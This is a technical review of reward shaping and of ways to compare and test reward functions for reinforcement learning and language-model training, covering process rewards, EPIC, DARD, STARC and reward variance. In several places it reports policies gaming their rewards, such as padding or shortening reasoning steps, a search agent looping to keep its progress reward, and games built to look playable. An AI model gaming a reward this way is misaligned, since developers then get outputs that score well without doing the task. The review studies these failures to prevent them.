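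Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With an illustrative threshold of 0.8, a step scoring 0.93 earns 0 and one scoring 0.13 loses 0.67. Adding steps can no longer raise the total reward but can lower it, which could push a policy towards using too few steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists using too few or overly short steps among the known ways of gaming reasoning rewards.

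The difference method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step's score counts as zero, and that step gets no extra reward. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they get rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The total always equals the first step's score, here 0.9, however many steps follow.

This resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because the policy writes the first step and can influence that score. For example, a policy that is right 60% of the time with first steps scoring 0.9 would earn an average reward of 0.6 × 5 + 0.9 = 3.9. A policy that is right 65% of the time with first steps scoring 0.5 would earn 0.65 × 5 + 0.5 = 3.75, so training favours the less accurate policy. The distortion is limited because the first step can earn at most 1 point.

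Using both changes beat the plain reward by only 0.9 points here, which could be due to chance. Gao, Xu and colleagues also found improvements on most measures for five other Qwen models, so step scores probably help a little once padding no longer raises the reward. All the models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and a better process reward model might help more.

The step labels were also lenient. A model continued the solution from each step eight times, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A mistake that the model can recover from 10% of the time therefore has a 57% chance of being labelled correct. Another objection is that a process reward model is one more large model to run during training. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point and derives step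 rewards from the policy itself instead.

One way to limit the damage is to use step scores only to rank correct answers against each other. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, describes a method called PAPO that does this. A padded wrong answer then can't score higher than a correct one, although a padded correct answer may still outscore a concise one.

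*SHAPE* (2026) divides a solution into segments and rewards each one for how much it raises the estimated potential of the reasoning so far. It also varies the discount with segment length to discourage long-winded reasoning. The 1999 proof uses a single fixed discount, so its guarantee doesn't automatically apply to *SHAPE*.

In GRPO's basic form, which gives each complete answer a single reward, true potential-based shaping would have no effect. All the answers to a prompt start from the same state, so the shaping changes each total by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes it. If a shaping term does change GRPO's updates, its potential must be nonzero at the end of at least some answers.

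*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) appears to be such a case. It uses a score for the quality of reasoning as the potential and claims that optimal policies stay the same. But the sum it derives for a GRPO answer is the quality score of the finished response, not zero, which makes it an ordinary bonus for good reasoning. The bonus might be harmless if it is too small to lift a wrong answer above a right one, but the theorem doesn't cover this, so it would have to be shown separately.

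### Potentials from a language model

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose a framework in which a language model breaks an agent's task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and then opening a door. The model also rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal, and a program uses this rating as the potential.

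This approach is appealing because the language model's ratings don't have to be right. In an endless task with a fixed subgoal, they could be wrong in every state without changing the optimal policies. In methods such as Text2Reward and Eureka, the language model writes the reward program itself, so its errors can change the optimal policies.

The guarantee is weaker in the framework as described for two reasons, the first of which concerns end states. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a task with three states and a discount of 0.9, where the best policy earns 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the theorem predicts that this falls by 1, to −0.1. They report 0.71, because the end state kept its potential, which added 0.81. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but a potential of −5 at the end state and 0 elsewhere would have changed it, because finishing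 would be worth −3.15 and standing still for ever would be worth −1. The language model's ratings can't be negative, but a high rating for a failed ending would cause the trapdoor problem.

The other weakness is that the formula rates both ends of each step against the old subgoal, even when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent picks up the key, which rates 1, and the next subgoal starts at a rating of 0.1. The program adds reward for arriving at 1 but later subtracts only 0.1, so the terms don't cancel and the agent in effect keeps the difference as a bonus for completing the subgoal. If the planner sets the same subgoal again, the agent can get the bonus again, much as the agent in the corridor could by re-entering B. Rating the new state against the *new* subgoal would restore the cancellation.

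A program should also store and reuse each state's rating. If a language model rates the same state 0.6 when the agent arrives and 0.5 when it leaves, the agent receives a small unearned reward.

Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether these potentials speed up learning. They switched shaping off in their only training experiment because calling a 14-billion-parameter model about twice per step would have taken weeks on their computers. The experiment tested only the subgoals, in a small game where an agent has to find a key and open a door. Agents with subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for agents without them. With three short runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The subgoals never advanced because the program that checked for completion didn't recognise the planner's instructions, such as "Turn left to face east again".

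### Bounded reward scores

Researchers also use "reward shaping" for something quite different, which is transforming a reward model's score before training on it. This adds no intermediate rewards and involves no potentials. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use it to limit over-optimisation. They compare each answer's score r with the score of a reference answer from the starting model and apply the sigmoid:

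new reward = sigmoid(r − r_reference)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer that scores 1 above the reference gets 0.73, one that scores 5 above gets 0.993, and one that scores 12 above gets barely more. A policy therefore gains almost nothing by raising an already high score, and very high scores are often the least reliable.

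The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover this transformation, which can change which policy is best. For example, if one policy's answers always score 1 above the reference, and another's score 5 above it half the time and 1 below it the rest of the time, the second policy has the higher average score, 2 against 1. After the transformation, the first has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.63. Fu and colleagues change the task deliberately, because they don't trust the original scores enough to want them maximised.

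They trained Gemma2 2B with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, compare the results with the starting model, adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no improvement:

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate after one pass |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1% |
| Scores limited to one standard deviation either side of the mean | 0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Scores rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
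| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference | 70.8% |

The collapse with raw scores is dramatic, but these runs used a very weak KL penalty (a weight of 0.005). In a separate test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but improved the win rate. Raw scores with a well-chosen penalty would have been a fairer comparison.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid improves peak performance only slightly. A developer who stopped the raw-score run at its best point would get a policy almost as good. But with the sigmoid, the win rate stays high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. The reward curve also flattens at about the right time, so the developer can tell when to stop without further testing.

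The benefit was smaller with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because extreme scores destabilise PPO's reward-predicting network, which GRPO doesn't have. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance this network must handle, but at their discount of 0.999 that limit is a million, so the experiments are much better evidence than the proof. With Qwen3 4B, raw scores caused no collapse and the sigmoid made little difference.

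Two of the researchers also compared 200 answers from policies trained with the sigmoid to the starting model's answers. They preferred the sigmoid policies' answers 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. They didn't judge the policies trained on raw scores. All the training data came from everyday dialogue, so the method is untested on reasoning.

The sigmoid also preserves the order of the scores. If the reward model ranks a confident wrong answer above a correct one, the wrong answer still receives a higher reward after the transformation, though by a smaller margin.

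## Comparing reward functions without training on them

Two reward functions can differ on every move and still favour the same behaviour. In the corridor with squares A, B and the goal, potential-based shaping changed the reward for every move, but the best policy was still to walk straight to the goal.

Two almost identical reward functions can also favour opposite behaviour. If one gives 0.01 for reaching the goal and the other deducts 0.01, they differ by only 0.02 on a single move, but the best policy under the second never enters the goal.

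A developer could train a policy on each reward and compare what the policies do. This takes a lot of computation, and a policy may perform badly because of the training rather than the reward. The comparison also shows how the policies behave in only one environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent that maximises the learned reward goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

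### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a direct measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has two steps:

1. Put each reward into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping.
2. Calculate how closely the two standard forms correlate over a sample of *transitions*, which are moves from one state to another by a particular action.

Write m(s) for the average reward for moving from state s to a randomly drawn state, and M for the average of m over all states. If the reward depends only on where a move starts and ends, the standard form is

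R(s, s′) + discount × m(s′) − m(s) − discount × M

Raising the potential of a state lowers the reward for every move out of it by the same amount. This lowers m for that state equally, so subtracting m cancels the change. The m(s′) term cancels the corresponding change for moves into the state.

In the corridor, m is 3.33 at B and 0 elsewhere, because only one of the three moves out of B pays 10 (counting staying put as a move). M is 1.11. The move from A to B then has a standard form of 0 + 0.9 × 3.33 − 0 − 0.9 × 1.11 = 2. The table also includes the reward with a bonus of 3 for entering B, which made circling pay:

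| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both | Reward with bonus | Its standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | −4.33 | 0 | −5.33 |
| B to goal | 10 | 5 | 5.67 | 10 | 4.67 |

The second step uses the Pearson distance:

distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, and 1 when the correlation is −1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. The plain and shaped rewards have the same standard form, so their distance is 0. The plain reward and the one with the bonus have a correlation of 0.952 over these three moves, so their distance is √(0.048 / 2) = 0.155. This distance is small even though the best policy under the reward with the bonus never reaches the goal.

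Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, provided that the sample covers the transitions the best policies make. The limit is the distance multiplied by 16 / (1 − discount), by the typical size of the reward, and by a factor of at least 1 for imperfect coverage. This limit can be very loose. In the corridor, it is well over 100 points, although the agent can't lose more than 9.

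EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that a test in a single environment could miss. On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that favour the same route when every move succeeds. Under one of them, falling off a "cliff" beside the route loses the agent 4 points. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under that reward takes a safer route despite a penalty of 1. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

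They also tested whether the distance predicts how well a policy will do. An agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal, and they trained policies on several rewards and scored them with the correct one. Higher returns are better:

| Reward used in training | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | Return in original maze | Return in new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
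| Correct reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the correct reward corresponded to a good policy, even in a maze with the wall moved. The researchers designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the measure fail. It matches the correct reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reached that spot, so Mirage appeared closer to the correct reward than any learned reward did. Adding an expert's moves to the sample revealed the difference.

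The researchers knew where the fault was, but a developer who doesn't know where a reward model is wrong can't be sure the sample includes those places. A policy trained to find high rewards may well reach them.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's averages include moves that the agent can't make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Including such moves does no harm if a formula sets a sensible reward for every move. But a learned reward is trained only on possible moves, so its scores for the others may be arbitrary.

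Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to predict which states the agent could reach next, and averages over moves to those states instead of random ones. One of its averages still pairs states that may not be connected, but those states are close to the move being evaluated.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD, two measures of the distance between reward functions, on a reward that was correct for possible moves, apart from harmless shaping, and pure noise for impossible ones. In a simulation where an agent avoids bouncing balls, a policy trained on this reward did as well as one trained on the shaped reward without noise. The noisy reward's distance from the correct one was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD.

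DARD also did better with learned rewards for a simulated robot arm:

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranked the worse reward as the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 give little indication that one policy will earn less than half as much reward as the other.

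DARD's accuracy depends on the environment staying the same after the comparison. If the home robot moves to a building with a lift, it can make journeys that were previously impossible, and DARD may have ignored the rewards for them. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD poorly suited to tasks where all nearby moves have nearly the same reward, such as when a robot moves in tiny steps. Small errors in the learned reward then outweigh the real differences.

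### Regret and STARC

Suppose a developer replaces one policy with another because a learned reward scores the new policy at least as highly. The *regret* is the return lost under the correct reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) expresses it as a fraction of the difference in return between the best and worst possible policies. In the corridor, walking to the goal gives a return of 9, the highest possible, and circling gives 0, the lowest. Switching from walking to circling therefore has a regret of 9 out of 9, or 100%.

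Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's guarantee measures the loss relative to the size of the numbers in the reward function, rather than to how much the agent could gain or lose. In an invented example, two reward functions both assign 10,000 to an impossible jump from A to the goal, but for the real move from B to the goal, one assigns 10 and the other −10. If the sample includes every pair of states equally often, the large shared number dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance is about 0.001 or less. Yet an agent that optimizes the second reward function never reaches the goal, so its regret under the first is 100%.

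They prove that EPIC has this weakness in every environment, meaning that no fixed multiple of the EPIC distance limits regret measured as a share of the range. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

Their own family of measures is called STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version works like this:

1. Choose a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and estimate its expected future reward from each state. This is the state's *value*.
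2. Give each action a standard score: its expected reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.
3. Divide all the scores by their overall size, so that the scale of the reward doesn't matter.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of scores.

The standard score is a kind of advantage, since it measures how much better an action is than the fixed policy's usual choice. It removes shaping and any reward differences that average out. If an action leads to two outcomes equally often, rewards of 10 for one and 0 for the other give the same score as a reward of 5 for each. Rewards for impossible moves don't affect the score.

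Suppose the fixed policy in the corridor chooses at random between finishing and turning back at B. Under the plain reward, its values are 7.56 at A and 8.40 at B. Finishing scores 10 − 8.40 = 1.60, and turning back scores 0.9 × 7.56 − 8.40 = −1.60. With the bonus of 3 for entering B, finishing scores −0.67 and turning back scores 0.67. After scaling, the two sets of scores are exact opposites, so STARC puts the two rewards at the largest possible distance, while EPIC put them 0.155 apart.

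In any environment with finitely many states and actions, the regret is at most a constant U times the STARC distance, and for some change of policy it is at least another constant L times that distance. The distance is therefore 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The upper limit is less useful when U is large. If U were 20, a distance of 0.05 would allow a regret of 100%.

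Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Distances from this version of STARC correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Changing how EPIC scales rewards and measures distance lowered its correlation to 0.052.

In small environments, a program can calculate STARC exactly. In larger ones, the developer has to train a network to estimate the fixed policy's values for each reward, then estimate the distance from samples. These estimates can be far too high. For a robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, with 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. But a developer who saw only the 0.90 might have rejected a good reward.

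### When most transitions are missing

The averages in these measures are also unreliable when the developer has only a small record of what the agent did. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a grid of 100 squares with at least 10,000 possible pairs of starting and ending squares. An agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of those pairs.

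An example with eight states and rewards that differ only by random shaping shows the effect on EPIC. The standardized reward for a given transition should be the same under every shaping, and it was when no transitions were missing. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing, although the reward before shaping was only 1.

Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) calculates its averages from the transitions in the record instead of assuming that every state leads to every other. This alone would leave some shaping behind, because the averages cover different sets of states and their potentials no longer cancel. SRRD therefore adds four more averages to cancel the leftover potentials. Two of these can still require transitions that the record lacks, but the choice of states makes it likely that some of the required transitions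 are present.

Nyanhongo and colleagues derive upper limits on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. If the largest potential equals the largest reward, the limits are 1/3 for SRRD, 2/3 for DARD and 1 for EPIC. However, they divide the remaining shaping by the number of terms in each formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD and EPIC. Without that division, SRRD and DARD have the same limit, so the theorem is weak evidence that SRRD is better than DARD.

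The experiments are more convincing. One compared two rewards that differed only by shaping, so the correct distance was 0, using transitions sampled from a 20-by-20 grid. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample always covered less than 10% of all pairs, and EPIC did almost as badly as comparing the raw rewards directly.

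The researchers also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, in settings that included video games, robot tasks and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and than DARD in 24. When the rewards were StarCraft II's own game scores, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. However, identifying an agent is a different task from predicting regret, and in some of the tests the researchers had added the kind of shaping that SRRD is designed to remove.

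Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their comparison, arguing that estimating a policy's values can take about as much computation as finding a policy, which defeats the purpose of comparing reward functions directly. Whether it takes that much probably depends on the task, since STARC never has to search for the best policy.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All four measures compare one reward with another. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead compares a reward with a person's ranking of behaviours, so it doesn't need a correct reward to compare against. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a reward for a self-driving car. Driving safely earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing costs 50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns an average of 0.9 × 10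 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than a parked car earns.

| Rank | By reward | By a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe driving (10) | Safe driving |
| 2 | 10% risk of a crash (4) | Staying parked |
| 3 | Staying parked (0) | 10% risk of a crash |
| 4 | Certain crash (−50) | Certain crash |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and reverse one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. It would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If there are ties, Kendall's tau-b adjusts the denominator. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same state, or from the same mix of states.

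The coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, however serious the error. A reward that ranked staying parked above safe driving, but got the other five pairs right, would also score 0.67. That reward would produce a useless car, whereas the one in the table favours a dangerous car over a parked one. Looking at the reversed pair is more informative. Here it shows that the crash penalty is too small and that any penalty above 90 would put the two behaviours in the right order.

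Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. The 11 participants had experience with reinforcement learning, and each worked under all three conditions in the table. The task was set in a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water and spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants studied an expert's ranking of 12 examples of behaviour, then chose between pairs of reward functions. A choice counted as successful if policies trained on the chosen reward function did better than those trained on the other.

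| What participants had besides the rewards and the expert's ranking | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 65% | 3.19 |
| The coefficient for each reward | 93% | 1.96 |
| The coefficient and a chart of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant. The 41% improvement in the paper's abstract seems to be relative, since the gain in the table is 28 to 30 percentage points. Participants also took less time on average with the coefficient, but that difference wasn't significant, and the times didn't include producing a ranking.

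The "expert" in this study was a program that ranked the examples by time spent not hungry, the same measure that decided whether a choice was successful. The coefficient was therefore computed from a ranking with no mistakes. The study shows that practitioners make better choices when they have an accurate score, but not that a real expert's ranking would produce an accurate score. Repeating the study with people ranking the videos would show how much their mistakes reduce the benefit.

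### What each measure takes for granted

| Measure | Needs a correct reward? | What it needs from the environment | Needs a person to rank behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yes | A broad sample of transitions, and sensible scores for impossible ones | No |
| DARD | Yes | A model of possible transitions that stays accurate | No |
| STARC | Yes | The ability to try actions and see what follows | No |
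| SRRD | Yes | A record of transitions, which can be incomplete | No |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | No | Varied examples of behaviour | Yes |

A developer who had the correct reward could train on it. The four distances are therefore most useful for testing a method of learning rewards on tasks where the correct reward is known, in the hope that the method works as well elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues suggest another use, when the correct reward is known but hard to calculate. If a reward that is easier to calculate is within an EPIC distance of 0.05 of the correct one, and a learned reward is within 0.10 of that easier reward, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the correct one.

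When nobody has a correct reward, one suggestion is to compare rewards learned by different methods and look for clusters, because the rewards in a large cluster are more likely to be right. This only works if the methods make different mistakes. The reward models that Christian and colleagues built on the same base model shared some of that model's biases, so they could form a tight cluster even if they were wrong.

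The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient depends instead on the competence of the person ranking the examples. The people who accepted wrong answers in the study by Wen and colleagues could also have ranked those answers above correct ones, and a reward with the same fault would then score close to 1. The coefficient also depends on the examples themselves. Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 examples gave nearly the same scores as 1,200 in their small grid world. But if a reward like Mirage gives too much reward for something that none of the examples shows, the ranking can't reveal it.

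The researchers tested all five measures on agents that act in games, simulations or recorded decisions, not on reward models for chatbots. The coefficient is the easiest to apply to chatbots because it requires only some answers and a person's preferences between them. When there are no ties, it equals twice the share of pairs on which the reward model and the person agree, minus 1, so it gives the same information as the reward model's accuracy on those comparisons.

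## Testing a reward by training on it

Accuracy on a set of comparisons and the distance between two rewards only predict how a reward will affect training. The direct test is to train one policy with the new reward and another without it, then compare what the two policies can do.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two policies should have the same starting model, the same amount of training and the same final test, so that only the reward differs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the amount of training can matter. Their method, DARS, gives an AI agent extra rewards for progress through a task. Their unshaped baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. The published GiGPO policies had trained for only 150 steps, while the DARS policies below trained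 for 500 to 850, so the researchers also trained baselines of their own for equally long:

| Task and model size (parameters) | DARS's lead over published baseline, in points | Lead over baseline with equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores, 1.5 billion | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Household chores, 7 billion | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Online shopping, 1.5 billion | 15.7 | −0.3 |
| Online shopping, 7 billion | 13.3 | 1.5 |

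In three of the four rows, most of the apparent benefit disappears once the baseline trains for as many steps. DARS steps also generally took longer, at 340 to 420 seconds compared with 270 to 400 for the baseline, partly because another language model has to label the agent's attempts.

Training twice with different random seeds gives two different policies, so a single pair of runs can mislead. On household chores, the smaller DARS model led by 3.3 points at step 200 in one pair of runs and by 0.8 in a later pair with a similar set-up. Testing one finished policy repeatedly doesn't measure this variation. The DARS policy in the table's first row scored 96.9% in all four tests, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it came from a single training run.

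The test also has to use the original task or a gold reward, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with their exact verifier, because a policy can earn a high shaped reward without improving at the task. *CogEvol* (2026), a developer's report on models that generate interactive lessons, describes a reward that produced educational games that looked convincing but couldn't be played. When a program operated the controls, these games scored 18.8, while games from the model released after the developers changed the reward scored 57.6. Human testers found 25% of pages unusable before the change and 10% after it, but those percentages seem to come from only 24 and 30 pages, so the program's scores are stronger evidence.

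### Learning speed, final performance and over-optimisation

A reward can help a policy learn faster without making it better in the end. The table gives DARS's lead over its baseline at different points in training, for models with 1.5 billion parameters that both started from the same untrained policy:

| Training step | Household chores | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| 150 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
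| 200 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 5.5 | |
| 400 | 7.1 | |
| 500 | 10.0 | |

On the shopping task, DARS only saved time. A developer who stopped at step 200 would have concluded the same about household chores, where the baseline scored 90.2% and DARS 91.0%. By step 500, the baseline had fallen to 86.9% and DARS had risen to 96.9%. Each method was run only once, so the baseline's decline might not happen again.

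Testing whether a reward resists over-optimisation takes longer, because the developer has to keep training and check whether the gold reward starts to fall. DARS did badly on this test in a third task, which was to answer questions with a search engine. When trained on the progress rewards alone, the policy eventually searched repeatedly without answering, because it could keep most of its progress reward that way. Even the policy's best version, from step 80, answered 36.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for the baseline.

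The researchers then added a bonus for answering and penalties for unsupported answers and for never answering. Those terms alone made the policy stop searching, but combining them with the progress rewards raised accuracy to 41.6%.

### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers the same way, so they have the same accuracy.

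The *reward variance* is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt. It is 0.000067 for the first reward model and 0.167 for the second, about 2,500 times as large. Ordinary policy training changes an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the mean. The best answer scores 0.01 above the mean under the first model and 0.5 above it under the second, so training with the first model pushes the policy towards that answer only one-fiftieth as strongly.

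Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

All else being equal, a variance 2,500 times lower makes this minimum about 14 times as long, though the actual time could be longer.

They also prove that a policy can learn quickly from a very inaccurate reward model. For example, a reward model might give a high score to one excellent answer out of 100 but rank the other 99 in exactly the wrong order. It is right about the 99 pairs that include the excellent answer and wrong about the other 4,851, so its accuracy is 2%. A policy that already gives the excellent answer occasionally will still learn to prefer it.

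Reward variance also depends on the policy, because it weights each answer by how often the policy gives it. A reward model that can only tell brilliant proofs from good ones gives almost no signal to a policy that can't write either. A stronger policy might learn quickly from the same reward model.

Accuracy matters more when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished answers. The size of the gaps between scores is then irrelevant, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

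### The experiment with an accurate but flat reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the comparisons came from the policy's own answers and how many from a public dataset. They also made a compressed copy of the gold reward, which kept every ranking but separated the answers less. All the rewards were then put on a common scale. The table leaves out two of the trained models:

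| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, three times with each reward. The compressed gold reward raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

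These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and flat, so the negative correlation doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. The gold reward was a model rather than human judgement.

For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the learned rewards were less resistant to over-optimisation: the gold score levelled off sooner than under the gold reward and could decline.

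### Whether rescaling within each group removes the problem

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the same advantages, even though their variance is 2,500 times as large.

The main experiment used RLOO, a training method that subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends. This doesn't settle whether the results hold under GRPO, because a constant scales every group of answers equally, while GRPO scales up the groups with the least variation in reward the most. The researchers say their conclusions also apply to GRPO, but their GRPO experiment compared public reward models and didn't include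 the compressed gold reward.

If compression shrinks all the gaps between scores in a group equally and the scores contain no error, the compressed reward should work as well as the original for training with GRPO. The result for perfectly accurate rewards therefore probably doesn't hold in that case.

Learned rewards contain errors, and GRPO magnifies them along with the real differences between answers. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the true scores are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the worst answer outscores the best about 24% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces the wrong answer at full strength. If the true scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, the worst answer almost never outscores the best. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Low variance is therefore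 more likely to make learning with GRPO noisy than slow.

Experiments support leaving out the division when scores are noisy and close together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that doing so improved the quality and variety of answers with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, but made little difference with a sparse, error-free reward. In a diagnostic run for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a policy learned faster and reached a higher peak without the division.

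Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a small shaping reward count as much as a large one, as with the bonus Wang and colleagues gave for good critiques. If four attempts at a task all fail and only one earns a shaping reward, that attempt's advantage is +1.73 whether the reward is 0.1 or 0.01.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in agents that received extra rewards for prediction. Training collapsed at every scale the researchers tried over a tenfold range, with final scores of 1%, 0% and 1%. A developer should therefore also test a shaping reward without the division before blaming its content.

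A related problem is that adding several rewards together before normalising them can hide how many criteria an answer met. If one of two answers meets one criterion and the other meets none, their totals are 1 and 0, and their advantages are +1 and −1. If the better answer meets two criteria, the advantages are still +1 and −1. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, which gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second.

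### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Before training on a reward model, developers usually screen it with a benchmark. RewardBench, for example, gives a reward model pairs of answers and counts how often it scores the better one higher. On most questions in RewardBench 2, its successor, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. If a reward model had an independent 80% chance of scoring the good answer above each bad one, it would pick the good answer only 51% of the time. The harder format leaves more room to tell strong reward models apart, but the benchmark result still depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on how far apart it scores them.

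Razin and colleagues trained several small language models on four public reward models with original RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. The most effective reward model depended on the policy being trained and wasn't always the most accurate one. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance. Training on it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but this didn't lead to a higher gold score. On this evidence, a benchmark can help rule out a poor reward model but is less useful for choosing between good ones. Four reward models are too few to show how well benchmark scores predict training results in general. In the reasoning-judge experiment, agreement with the gold judge also didn't predict which judges trained better policies.

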